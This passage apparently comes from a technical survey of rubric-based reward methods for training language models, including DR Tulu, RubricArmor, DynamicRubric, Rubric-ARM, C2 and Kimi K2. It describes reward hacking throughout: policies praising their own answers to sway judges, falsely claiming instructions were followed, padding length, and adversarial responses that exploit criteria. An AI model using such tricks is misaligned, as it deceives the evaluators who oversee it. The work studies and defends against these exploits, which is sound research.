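A language model first listed 5 to 15 differences between the two responses in each pair. On UltraFeedback, one of four datasets, this gave 3,151 candidate criteria, which the researchers merged and narrowed to 20. A repair step keeps a criterion only if the response that people preferred scores higher on it in a large enough share of pairs, because a common difference may not predict which response people prefer. The longer response, for example, may win only about half of the time. Across several sources of rubrics, the repair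 step raised the judges' accuracy in predicting human choices from 65.0% to 68.6%.

A separate repair method, like RubricArmor, uses an attacker model to write responses that should score highly while violating a criterion's purpose. A second model confirms the violations. For example, a fluent answer might invent a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days. An editor model receives these failures, along with correct and incorrect verdicts on ordinary pairs, and proposes changes to the criterion, such as capping the score or listing things not to reward. The researchers accept a change if it makes the criterion harder to exploit without reducing agreement among judges too much. The attack success rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519.

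More than a third of the attacks still worked, so a policy in training could probably find some of the same weaknesses. Roy and colleagues also compared six methods for producing rubrics. The method with the highest agreement among judges was not the most resistant to attacks, which is further evidence against using consensus as a measure of quality.

### Expert writing as the standard

Meta's researchers wanted a standard from outside the judges but did not want to collect new ratings, so they used texts that experts had already written. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in full, which Meta had first announced in September.

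In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote replacements of similar length for an abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion removed from computer science papers. The same two models then judged whether the original or the replacement was better, seeing each pair in both orders. The judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had designed for the task, the replacement scored higher than the original every time.

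Preferring the model's section to the expert's is an error only if the expert's is better. There is some precedent for this error, as *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) notes that language models preferred their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners. But experts don't always write better than models. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found AI-written peer reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure it tried. Former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in most blind comparisons, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). Writing a peer review is a different task from writing a paper's introduction, but if the model's text were better, a rubric that had to favour the expert would reward the policy for worse writing.

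Li and colleagues refined the instructions for writing rubrics instead of editing each rubric separately. A model follows these instructions to write criteria for a paper's missing section, without seeing the original. A judge scores the expert's version and a model's version of the section against the criteria. Another model then receives the average gap between the scores and the cases where the expert's version scored lower, and revises the instructions to widen the gap. Its prompt specifies "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and a length limit stops it from simply adding requirements.

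In a trial with eight papers for refinement and five for validation, the average gap on the validation papers (the experts' score minus the model's) began at −4.2 points. It became positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. Over the run, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

The early rubrics were long lists of the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. They rewarded "mini-papers", the researchers' term for introductions or conclusions that repeat material from the whole paper, and penalised experts for deliberately leaving details out. The later rubrics rewarded selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose. RRD, by contrast, splits broad criteria into more detailed ones, which can favour the kind of coverage that the early rubrics rewarded.

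Li and colleagues also checked whether the refined rubrics measured quality or just human authorship. The human sections scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's when they came from high-quality papers, 0.95 higher for medium-quality papers and 0.37 higher for low-quality ones. The rubrics therefore track quality among human texts. But even the sections from low-quality papers scored higher than GPT-5.6's, so the check doesn't rule out that the rubrics also reward sounding human.

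### Training a writer on the new rubrics

The researchers call the full method reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. They trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 missing sections from 561 papers, and a much larger Qwen model judged the rollouts. After one round of training, they refined the rubrics again to find the differences that remained between the trained policy and the experts, then trained on both sets of rubrics. They used a third set only for testing. The table gives scores from a different judge, GPT-5.6, on a scale where the experts' sections score 10.

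| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics (testing only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

One set of refined rubrics wasn't enough. In the first round, the policy learned to outscore the experts on the rubrics it trained on, but it got much worse on the second set and no better on the third. The next round brought its score on the second set back to 10.4, the level before training, and raised its score on the third to 9.6.

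Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score on the three sets, which puts the trained policy first with 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4. The comparison favours the trained policy because it had trained on two of the three sets, and the two models tie on the third. The second set is also a poor test of expert quality, since eight of the ten models tested on it scored above the experts.

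The researchers ran one round of training on two other tasks. On the task of continuing stories by prize-winning authors, the policy's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above the next-best model's 6.8. On Wikipedia sections, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. The researchers suggest that the Qwen judge used in training may have been too weak to recognise better Wikipedia writing.

The style of the stories changed in ways their scores did not reflect. The average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human texts, and semicolons went from much rarer than in the human texts to more common. Adding a program that rewarded similarity to the human text on such features cut the average sentence to 20 words and brought semicolons back to nearly the human rate. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without this correction, so the judge had apparently not detected the distortion.

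### The 38 human judgments

The researchers also compared texts from the trained policy and the untrained Qwen3.5-27B without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained policy's text for 16 of 18 sections from their own papers and for 19 of 20 story continuations. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work with the words "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)".

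These results are unlikely to be due to chance. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate would be about 65% to 99% for papers and 75% to nearly 100% for stories. An author is also well placed to notice when a section misrepresents the paper. But the people making the judgments had also designed the method and knew which faults it should remove. Someone who has spent months studying "mini-papers" can recognise one without a label, and may object to it more than other readers would.

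The researchers also compared the trained policy's sections only with the untrained model's, not with the experts' originals, so the 38 judgments don't show that the policy writes as well as an expert. They don't show that expert texts were necessary either, because a policy trained on ordinary rubrics might also have beaten the untrained model. In a stronger test, independent experts would judge three unlabelled versions of each section: the original, one from a policy trained on ordinary rubrics and one from a policy trained on the refined rubrics.

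## Updating the rubric during training in DR Tulu and later systems

Li and colleagues had to refine their rubrics again after one round of training because the policy had learned to outscore the experts on the first set without improving on new ones. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 revise their rubrics during training, in some cases at every step.

A fixed rubric gives less guidance as the policy improves. Under GRPO, a criterion that every rollout meets, or that every rollout fails, doesn't affect which response training favours. If each of eight rollouts independently meets a criterion half of the time, all eight get the same verdict in fewer than 1% of groups. Once the policy meets the criterion 95% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups. By then the policy has often learned what the criterion was meant to reward, but the responses may still differ in quality in ways that no other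 criterion covers.

Training also produces faults that the rubric doesn't cover. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) cites an earlier finding that policies learned to praise their own answers, for example by introducing advice as the most relevant available. LLM judges often accepted this praise as true. A rubric's author could have added a criterion against self-praise, but only after seeing it happen.

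### How DR Tulu adds and removes criteria

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to research a question and write a long report with citations. The model, which started as Qwen3-8B, searches the web and scientific papers before it answers. They first trained it to imitate 16,000 examples, mostly from GPT-5, and then used a variant of GRPO on about 9,000 prompts.

A rubric for a research report is hard to write in advance because its author may not know which facts a good report would contain. The researchers therefore ran a web search on each question before training and gave the results to GPT-4.1, which wrote the first criteria. These criteria stay in use throughout training. For the 4,000 prompts from Gunjal and colleagues' datasets, the researchers used the existing rubrics instead.

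At each training step, GPT-4.1 receives the question, all the rollouts with their search results, and the current criteria. It then writes positive criteria for strengths or newly found facts that the rubric doesn't cover, and negative ones for common faults, such as copying passages word for word from a source to make the citations look precise. GPT-4.1 has more information than the policy had in any single rollout, because it receives the search results from all of them.

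The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each final answer a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. It grades the answer without the search results, so it gets the facts in them only from the wording of the criteria.

Without a limit, the list would grow at every step. After scoring the rollouts, the system deletes any added criterion on which all of them scored the same. It ranks the remaining added criteria by the standard deviation of the rollouts' scores and keeps a fixed number from the top.

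This rule keeps the criteria that best separate the current rollouts, which aren't always the most important ones. With yes-or-no verdicts, a criterion that half the rollouts meet has a standard deviation of 0.5. A criterion that one rollout in eight fails has a standard deviation of 0.33, so it ranks lower even if that failure is dangerous. The rule can also remove a penalty because it worked. For example, once no rollout copies its sources, the criterion against copying has a standard deviation of zero and the system deletes it. If copying returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again.

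### How much the changing criteria helped

DR Tulu averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks that require long answers, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9. The changing criteria seem to explain only a small part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, although the gap was widening as training went on.

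They also compared fixed rubrics in a shorter, 500-step experiment, starting from an average score of 54.7. Using a single general rubric for every question raised the average to 54.8, rubrics written without a search raised it to 55.6, and search-based rubrics raised it to 56.7. Nearly all of the gain from search-based rubrics came from a scientific literature benchmark, where the score rose from 73.4 to 82.8. Scores on two of the other three benchmarks fell slightly. This may be because all the training prompts in this experiment were scientific.

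A strong model doesn't seem to be essential for writing new criteria. When Qwen3-8B replaced the GPT models as both judge and writer, the policy gained 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. Unlike the GPT models, Qwen3-8B saw only the final answers, because the search results didn't fit in its context.

### Comparing the current policy with a reference policy

Rezaei and colleagues, at Scale AI and the University of Arizona, published a related method a month before DR Tulu. It starts from a human-written rubric for each prompt. At each step, o3-mini compares a response from the current policy with one from a reference policy, which is either the initial policy or the policy from the previous step. o3-mini lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into criteria. It is instructed to look for criteria that distinguish helpful responses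 from those "gaming the system".

The system compares eight such pairs per prompt and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. The judge applies them together with the human-written ones. Unlike DR Tulu, the system starts a new list of added criteria at every step, so it doesn't need a rule for removing old ones.

The researchers also derived a limit on the harm from missing criteria. Let $g_U$ be the training gradient under a complete rubric, $g_R$ the gradient under the actual one, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

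$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

Each true criterion the system adds lowers this limit. The proof depends on how much the missing part of the reward varies between responses, so leaving out a criterion does no harm if every response would meet it. The result doesn't cover the harm from adding a wrong criterion.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on general prompts and on expert-written science and maths problems. The first two columns below give scores on new prompts with human-written criteria. The AlpacaEval results come from the general training and the GPQA-Diamond results from the expert training.

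| Rubric in training | General | Expert | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Human-written, fixed | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, initial policy as reference | 62.7 | 41.4 | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
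| Plus criteria from pairs, previous policy as reference | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

The largest gain over fixed rubrics was 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but it fell to 2.4 points after adjustment for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. The gains of about 2 points on human-written criteria are better evidence, because those criteria stayed fixed and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the responses. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the improvement there could easily be noise.

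Rubric items generated from single responses did almost as well on the human-written criteria as items generated by comparing pairs, even though the single responses came from the initial policy and couldn't show faults that developed during training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a longer rubric.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) had less success with the method in *EvoRubrics*, where they compared it with their own on HealthBench-Hard. Qwen3-8B trained with it earned 37.7% of the available points, about the same as with fixed physician-written rubrics (38.3%). Qwen3-4B earned 8.0%, against 27.8% with the fixed rubrics. They ran each experiment once, so the Qwen3-4B result may reflect one failed run.

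### Training the rubric writer on old or current responses

DR Tulu and Online Rubrics Elicitation both prompt an existing model to write criteria. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, describes a system that trains the model that writes the criteria along with the policy. This generator, a copy of Qwen3-8B, reads a prompt and eight responses from the current policy, then writes yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A judge whose parameters stay fixed applies the criteria to all eight responses.

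The generator earns part of its reward for criteria that split the responses. If a share $\bar v$ of the responses meets a criterion, the criterion contributes in proportion to $\bar v(1-\bar v)$, which is highest when half of them meet it. This value would be the same if every verdict were reversed, so it can't tell a good criterion from one that favours worse responses. The other part of the reward supplies a direction. The judge applies the same criteria to a separate list of responses already ranked from best to worst, and the generator receives

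$$\sum_{i<j}\frac{\log\sigma(S_i-S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}$$

where $S_i$ is the score of the response in place $i$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The reward rises as the scores agree better with the ranking, and mistakes near the top cost the most.

The researchers then tested whether the generator needs to be trained on responses from the current policy. They trained a generator $G_1$ on responses from the original policy $P_0$, and used $G_1$ to train an improved policy $P_1$. They trained $G_1$ further, either on more responses from $P_0$ or on responses from $P_1$. The version trained on $P_1$'s responses, $G_2$, improved more, while further training on $P_0$'s responses sometimes made the generator worse. They also continued training $P_1$ with either $G_1$ or $G_2$, and the policy trained with $G_2$ did better on all four writing and conversation benchmarks.

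The policy comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freshness, because $G_2$ also had more training than $G_1$. A better control would have been a generator with as much training as $G_2$, but on old responses. The generator comparison partly addresses this, because extra training alone didn't produce the same improvement.

The researchers also compared DynamicRubric with fixed rubrics, which a 235-billion-parameter model wrote from the prompts alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the trained policies.

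| Training signal for Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Fixed rubrics | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

When GPT-4.1 graded the same policies, DynamicRubric led by 3.4 to 13.0 points. But its rubric generator saw the responses and had trained on ranked examples, while the writer of the fixed rubrics did neither. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the lead came from updating the rubric.

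In one published example, two responses estimate the angular momentum of a hurricane, and one assumes an implausibly fast rotation. Both responses scored 15 points on the untrained generator's criteria, such as using the correct formula. On the trained generator's criteria, the better response scored 53 points and the other 24. Yet none of the eight criteria in the example covers whether the rotation speed is plausible. They reward features such as stating the values used and describing the hurricane as a disc, which a policy could learn to include in a wrong answer.

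### Updating at every step or when rewards stop varying

EvoRubrics updates its rubric generator at every training step. The policy and the generator share one base model, each with its own small set of extra weights. For each question, the policy writes several responses and the generator writes several rubrics. The judge grades every response against every rubric, and a response's reward is its average score. The generator's reward depends partly on how well its rubrics separate the responses in these scores.

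Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, argue that the timing of updates should depend on the rewards. They reproduced the approach of an earlier system, EvoLM, which alternates between training the policy and training the rubric generator for fixed numbers of steps. These regular updates did not keep the rewards informative. On 100 test prompts, 27% to 32% of groups had identical rewards at each check up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000. Their judge was a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that gave one overall score per response, which probably made ties more common.

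When the rewards within a group are very similar, RACE first checks why. If the responses are nearly identical, it leaves the group out of training. If the responses differ but get similar scores, it treats the rubric as the cause and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for training the rubric generator. It switches to training the generator when too many groups have high and nearly equal rewards, and switches back when the generator stops improving.

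RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.0 for fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1. It scored 71.3 with a fixed schedule but the same sorting of groups, so the timing seems to matter. The benchmarks test maths, code, reasoning and knowledge, which makes the scores less dependent on a judge's preferences. They don't test the open-ended writing for which rubrics are most useful.

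### Keeping a moving rubric on course

A changing rubric makes rewards from different stages of training hard to compare. This isn't a problem for GRPO, which compares only responses that the judge graded with the same criteria at the same step, but developers need to compare rewards across stages to decide when to stop training. A flat reward could mean that the policy has stalled or that the criteria have become harder, and a rising reward could mean that the criteria have become easier. *DecoEvo* addresses the risk of easier criteria by keeping rubric updates independent of the policy's score. Rezaei and colleagues instead tracked progress on a fixed set of human-written criteria, which also works for the other systems.

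The more serious objection is that the criteria may drift from what people want, because a criterion can separate responses without rewarding the better ones. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, but they present the remark that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a strength missing from the rubric. A new criterion for this remark would therefore reward an error.

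Each system therefore has an anchor, something that stays fixed or ties new criteria to an earlier standard.

| System | When the criteria change | Anchor | Source of the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Every step | Initial criteria, which stay in use | Mostly GPT-4.1 with web search |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Every step | Original rubric, which stays in use | People |
| DynamicRubric | Between rounds of policy training, and for each new set of responses | Ranked responses | GPT-4's rankings |
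| EvoRubrics | Every step | Similarity to existing rubrics, and improvement on them | Physicians |
| RACE | When rewards stop varying | Unchanged judge and the old rubric's ranking | Language models |

Keeping the original criteria in the rubric gives only limited protection. Once every rollout meets them, they no longer affect the advantages, so only the newer criteria determine which responses training favours. The original criteria matter again only if some rollouts fail them.

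RACE's anchor is weakest when the old rubric failed to distinguish between responses and gave the whole group the same score. The generator earns a reward when its new rubric ranks a saved pair of responses in the same order as the old one. If the old scores are tied, a fixed rule decides which response counts as better, so the generator learns to favour a response that may be no better than the other, or worse.

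In DynamicRubric, removing the ranked responses from the generator's training lowered its average accuracy on six sets of ranked responses only slightly, from 58.1% to 56.9%. But the anchor may still be necessary. Ties counted as errors, so criteria that merely separated responses could raise accuracy, and the generator's instructions already required that a "yes" always describe something good. Drift might also take more rounds of training to appear.

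To test how an anchor affects the policy itself, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with and without the physicians' rubrics as an anchor. The table shows the share of available points on HealthBench-Hard and on Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset, a score out of 10 for the second turn of MT-Bench conversations, and the share of FollowBench instructions that the policy followed completely.

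| Rubrics in training | HealthBench-Hard | Gunjal and colleagues' medical set | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 23.8% | 45.7% | 6.44 | 38.8% |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8% | 42.2% | 4.01 | 32.5% |
| Changing, without an anchor | 34.0% | 41.7% | 4.84 | 34.5% |
| Changing, with an anchor | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.11 | 53.9% |

Without an anchor, the policy improved on HealthBench-Hard but got worse on the other three tests. Fixed rubrics led to similar losses, so drift is not necessarily the cause. With the anchor, the policy improved on all four. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gains may be specific to that judge.

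The generators don't clearly show drift either. Ding and colleagues used the generators' rubrics to choose between responses in RubricBench. The unanchored generator's accuracy on safety questions was 53.8%, compared with 28.8% for the original Qwen3-4B. They suggest that it had drifted towards the concern with safety in its medical training data. But the fine-tuned model it was trained from had already reached 57.5%, so training without an anchor didn't cause the difference. Accuracy on instruction-following questions stayed at 45.2%. Training with the anchor changed the generator much more, lowering its accuracy on safety to 35.0% and raising it on instruction following to 59.7%.

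## Training the judge in Rubric-ARM and Kimi K2

The systems in the previous section changed the criteria during training but not the judge that applied them. A better rubric doesn't help if the judge misapplies it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that rejected a correct two-paragraph response because it counted three paragraphs. Several groups have therefore trained the judge itself, mostly on pairs of responses with a recorded preference.

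### One reward for the rubric writer and the judge

Xu and colleagues' system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two copies of Qwen3-8B. One copy, the generator, reads a prompt and writes a rubric without seeing any responses. The other, the judge, reads the prompt, the rubric and two responses, comments on each criterion and chooses the better response. Both models receive a reward of 1 if the judge's choice matches the preference in the data and 0 if it doesn't. The judge also receives a reward for following the required format.

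In one example, a prompt describes the suffering that wars cause and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One response discusses armed conflict, while the other, which is labelled as better in the data, calls a thumb war friendly competition. The trained generator's first criterion is that the response must directly address whether a thumb war is violent. The judge chooses the second response because the first never mentions thumb wars. If the rubric had only required a thorough discussion of violence, the judge might have chosen the first, and then neither model would have received a reward. The generator can therefore learn which criteria are useful without anyone grading its rubrics.

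The rubric generator and the judge both start by imitating synthetic rubrics and judgments. They then go through three rounds of GRPO, each on new data. Each round trains the judge first, with the generator fixed, and then the generator, with the judge fixed. While the judge trains, the generator writes one rubric for each pair and the judge reuses it.

### Why the two models take turns

If the rubric generator and the judge changed at the same time, a rubric that led the judge to the right choice at one step could mislead it at the next. Xu and colleagues also argue that the judge should train first because the generator's updates are noisier.

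Let $p$ be the probability that the judge's choice matches the label under a given rubric. Let $u_J$ be the direction in which the judge's parameters would have to move to make the correct verdict more likely, and $u_R$ the direction that would make the generator more likely to write the same rubric again. With the rubric fixed, the variance of the judge's gradient is

$$p(1-p)\,\|u_J\|^2$$

The generator's gradient has a variance of

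$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,\|u_R\|^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}(p\,u_R)$$

The first term comes from uncertainty about the judge's verdict. The second comes from the many different rubrics the generator could have written, each pushing its parameters in a different direction. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 for every rubric and both directions have length 1. The judge's variance is then 0.24, and the generator's is 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60.

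This argument only loosely supports the schedule. The theorem assumes that $u_R$ is large enough relative to $u_J$, which Xu and colleagues justify by noting that both models write texts of similar length. The derivation also leaves out GRPO's subtraction of the group's average reward, which would remove the 0.36 in this example. Finally, it compares a judge update with a generator update and doesn't test whether alternating training is better than simultaneous training.

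The researchers tested both training orders. Training the judge first gave an average accuracy of 74.8% on ten sets of response pairs, compared with 72.4% when the generator went first. About 70% of that gap came from one set, which tests precise instruction following. On the other nine, the average difference was 0.8 points.

### How accurate the trained judge became

Rubric-ARM's headline gain of 4.7% is the percentage-point difference between its score of 74.8% and the 70.1% of Rubric-RM, an earlier system that trains a generator and a judge separately by imitation. The relative gain is 6.7%. Qwen3-8B scored 58.9% when only prompted to write and apply rubrics, so imitation probably accounts for most of the total improvement. Rubric-ARM also slightly outperformed the best 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge in the comparison, which scored 74.0%.

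Rubric-ARM's lead over Rubric-RM was smaller, at 63.2% to 60.3%, on a benchmark of creative and professional writing that none of the trained judges had seen in training. Changing the order of the two responses moved Rubric-ARM's accuracy by 1.3 points on average, compared with 22.1 points for a reasoning judge called RRM-7B. Xu and colleagues shuffled the responses during training, which probably explains much of this stability.

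### Scoring one response at a time

Rubric-ARM compares two responses, but GRPO needs a reward for each one. Xu and colleagues therefore have the policy write one reference response by choosing the most probable token at each step. The judge compares every rollout with this reference in both orders. The rollout earns 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how often it wins, which means many rollouts must receive the same reward.

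*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, trains a judge to score each response alone. Each criterion contributes the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", rather than a yes-or-no verdict. If the judge gives "true" a probability of 95% on one criterion and 60% on another, with the rest on "false", the criteria contribute 0.9 and 0.2.

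The training data still contain only preferences between pairs. The judge therefore scores both responses several times, and each score for the preferred response earns a reward if it is higher than the other response's average. Each score for the other response earns a reward if it is lower than the preferred response's average. If the true gap between the responses is $\Delta$ and each score has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that a score earns the reward is

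$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of scores per response. When $\Delta=\sigma$, this probability rises from 76% with one score each to 81% with four, and it can't exceed 84%.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the probabilities helped to break ties on one dataset but helped little or not at all on the other. On 488 pairs from InFoBench, yes-or-no verdicts had produced 140 ties. The probabilities picked the right response in 98 of these, and random numbers did in 63. On IFBench, the probabilities were right in 68 of 115 ties, and random numbers in 67. On both datasets, the probabilities also preserved more than 90% of the choices that were already correct.

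Rubric-ARROW averaged 73.1% on the same ten sets of pairs, slightly below Rubric-ARM. It was first trained to imitate existing rubrics and verdicts from GPT-5-mini, and it scored 69.3% before reinforcement learning began.

### Training policies with the two judges

Both teams used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the table, Skywork is a conventional reward model and RM-R1 is a judge that reasons before choosing. The IFEval column shows the average of the benchmark's four scores.

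| Source of the reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| RM-R1 | 78.4 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| Rubric-ARROW before reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 51.4 | 44.9 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.9 | 49.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 81.0 | 56.2 | 44.8 |

The IFEval results are the most convincing because a program checks them. Training the Rubric-ARROW judge with reinforcement learning raised the policy's IFEval score by 1.7 points and its length-adjusted win rate by 4.4. The Rubric-ARM judge was more accurate than the Rubric-ARROW judge. It produced a policy with a higher raw win rate but a lower length-adjusted one, which suggests that the Rubric-ARM judge rewarded length more.

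Rubric-ARM's advantage over Rubric-RM as a judge carried over only partly to the policies trained with it. When Xu and colleagues used each judge to choose pairs for direct preference optimization, the Rubric-ARM policy led by 0.9 points on IFEval, 0.7 on InFoBench and 1.2 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, but by 4.9 on Arena-Hard.

Jiang and colleagues also checked for overoptimisation with best-of-$n$ sampling on 100 prompts, using a stronger model to score the responses that each judge selected. Beyond eight candidates per prompt, the quality of Rubric-RM's and Skywork's selections began to fall, while Rubric-ARROW's stayed close to the best available. Best-of-$n$ sampling is a milder test than training, because training can move the policy towards responses that the original policy would almost never write.

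### A judge that can reject its rubric

Rubric-ARM's judge always uses the rubric it receives. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found that using a bad rubric can be worse than having none. They had judges compare 300 difficult pairs of responses, with rubrics from the same base model. A judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred response from the other, so some of this difference is due to how the rubrics were selected.

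C2 trains the judge to recognise rubrics that would mislead it. For each training pair, the researchers first measure the untrained judge's margin, which is the log-probability of the correct choice minus that of the wrong one. They then sample 16 rubrics and measure the margin again with each. A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric, and as misleading if it makes the margin negative and smaller. For example, if the margin without a rubric is 0.4, a rubric that raises it to 0.9 is helpful, one that lowers it to −0.5 is misleading, and one that lowers it to 0.2 is neither.

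The generator learns through direct preference optimization from the most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair of responses. The judge learns through GRPO to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing a response. At inference, if the judge labels a rubric as misleading, the system discards the judge's choice and runs the judge again without the rubric.

On four benchmarks, the Qwen3-8B version of C2 averaged 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. That judge scored 78.4% when given rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger. The older and weaker Tulu3-8B improved from 55.0% to 58.3%, far below the 70.4% it reached with the larger model's rubrics. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens per judgment, but it kept a lead of two to three points on RewardBench when the ordinary judge used as many tokens on repeated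 votes.

Kawabata and Sugawara also varied the share of bad rubrics from 10% to 90%. The ordinary Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3-8B and mostly good rubrics, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge, perhaps because it rejected some useful rubrics.

The policies also improved. With Qwen3-8B, direct preference optimization on C2's choices gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 40.9%, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary judge's choices. With Tulu3-8B, the rates were 25.0% and 19.0%.

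### Kimi K2 grades its own responses

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a trained judge in Kimi K2, a production model with about a trillion parameters. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls the method a self-critique rubric reward, because K2 serves as both the policy and the judge. Moonshot first trained K2 to judge with a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a prompt and ranks them by comparing pairs against three kinds of rubric.

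Core rubrics describe the general qualities Moonshot wants in an assistant. One is clarity and relevance, according to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025). Prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot's data team also writes rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria are mandatory, but K2 can otherwise weigh the rubrics against its own preferences, so the written criteria don't fully determine the reward.

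As the policy changes, Moonshot keeps updating the judge with K2's current responses to tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems. If the judge prefers a confident but wrong solution, the error shows up when the solution is checked against the answer key. Moonshot expects this training to also improve the judge's decisions on tasks without an answer key.

This is plausible for factual accuracy and reasoning, which matter in both essays and proofs, but less so for tone or creativity, which an answer key doesn't cover. Using one model for both roles adds another risk. If K2 doesn't detect a flaw when writing a response, it may also miss it when grading.

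In describing the reward, Moonshot doesn't explain how it converts rankings into numerical rewards or how it updates the judge. It also doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people, or compare the updated judge with a fixed one. K2's strong performance isn't enough to show whether the method works, because K2 also trained on many tasks with exact checks. Moonshot evidently didn't rely on the judge alone for complex instructions, since it added a separate check for responses that falsely state that an instruction was followed.

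The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (February 2026) describes a broader version, in which Moonshot uses language-model judges for chat, coding agents, search agents and generated documents, in addition to exact checks. The judges assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make reward hacking harder, but doesn't specify in its description of the rewards whether the policy still judges itself or whether checkable tasks still update the judge. Moonshot released a newer model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026), so its current method may differ again.

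### Searching for responses that the reward model misjudges

Updating a judge on the policy's responses corrects only the mistakes that those responses reveal. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) deliberately search for mistakes using REFORM, a method for conventional reward models without rubrics.

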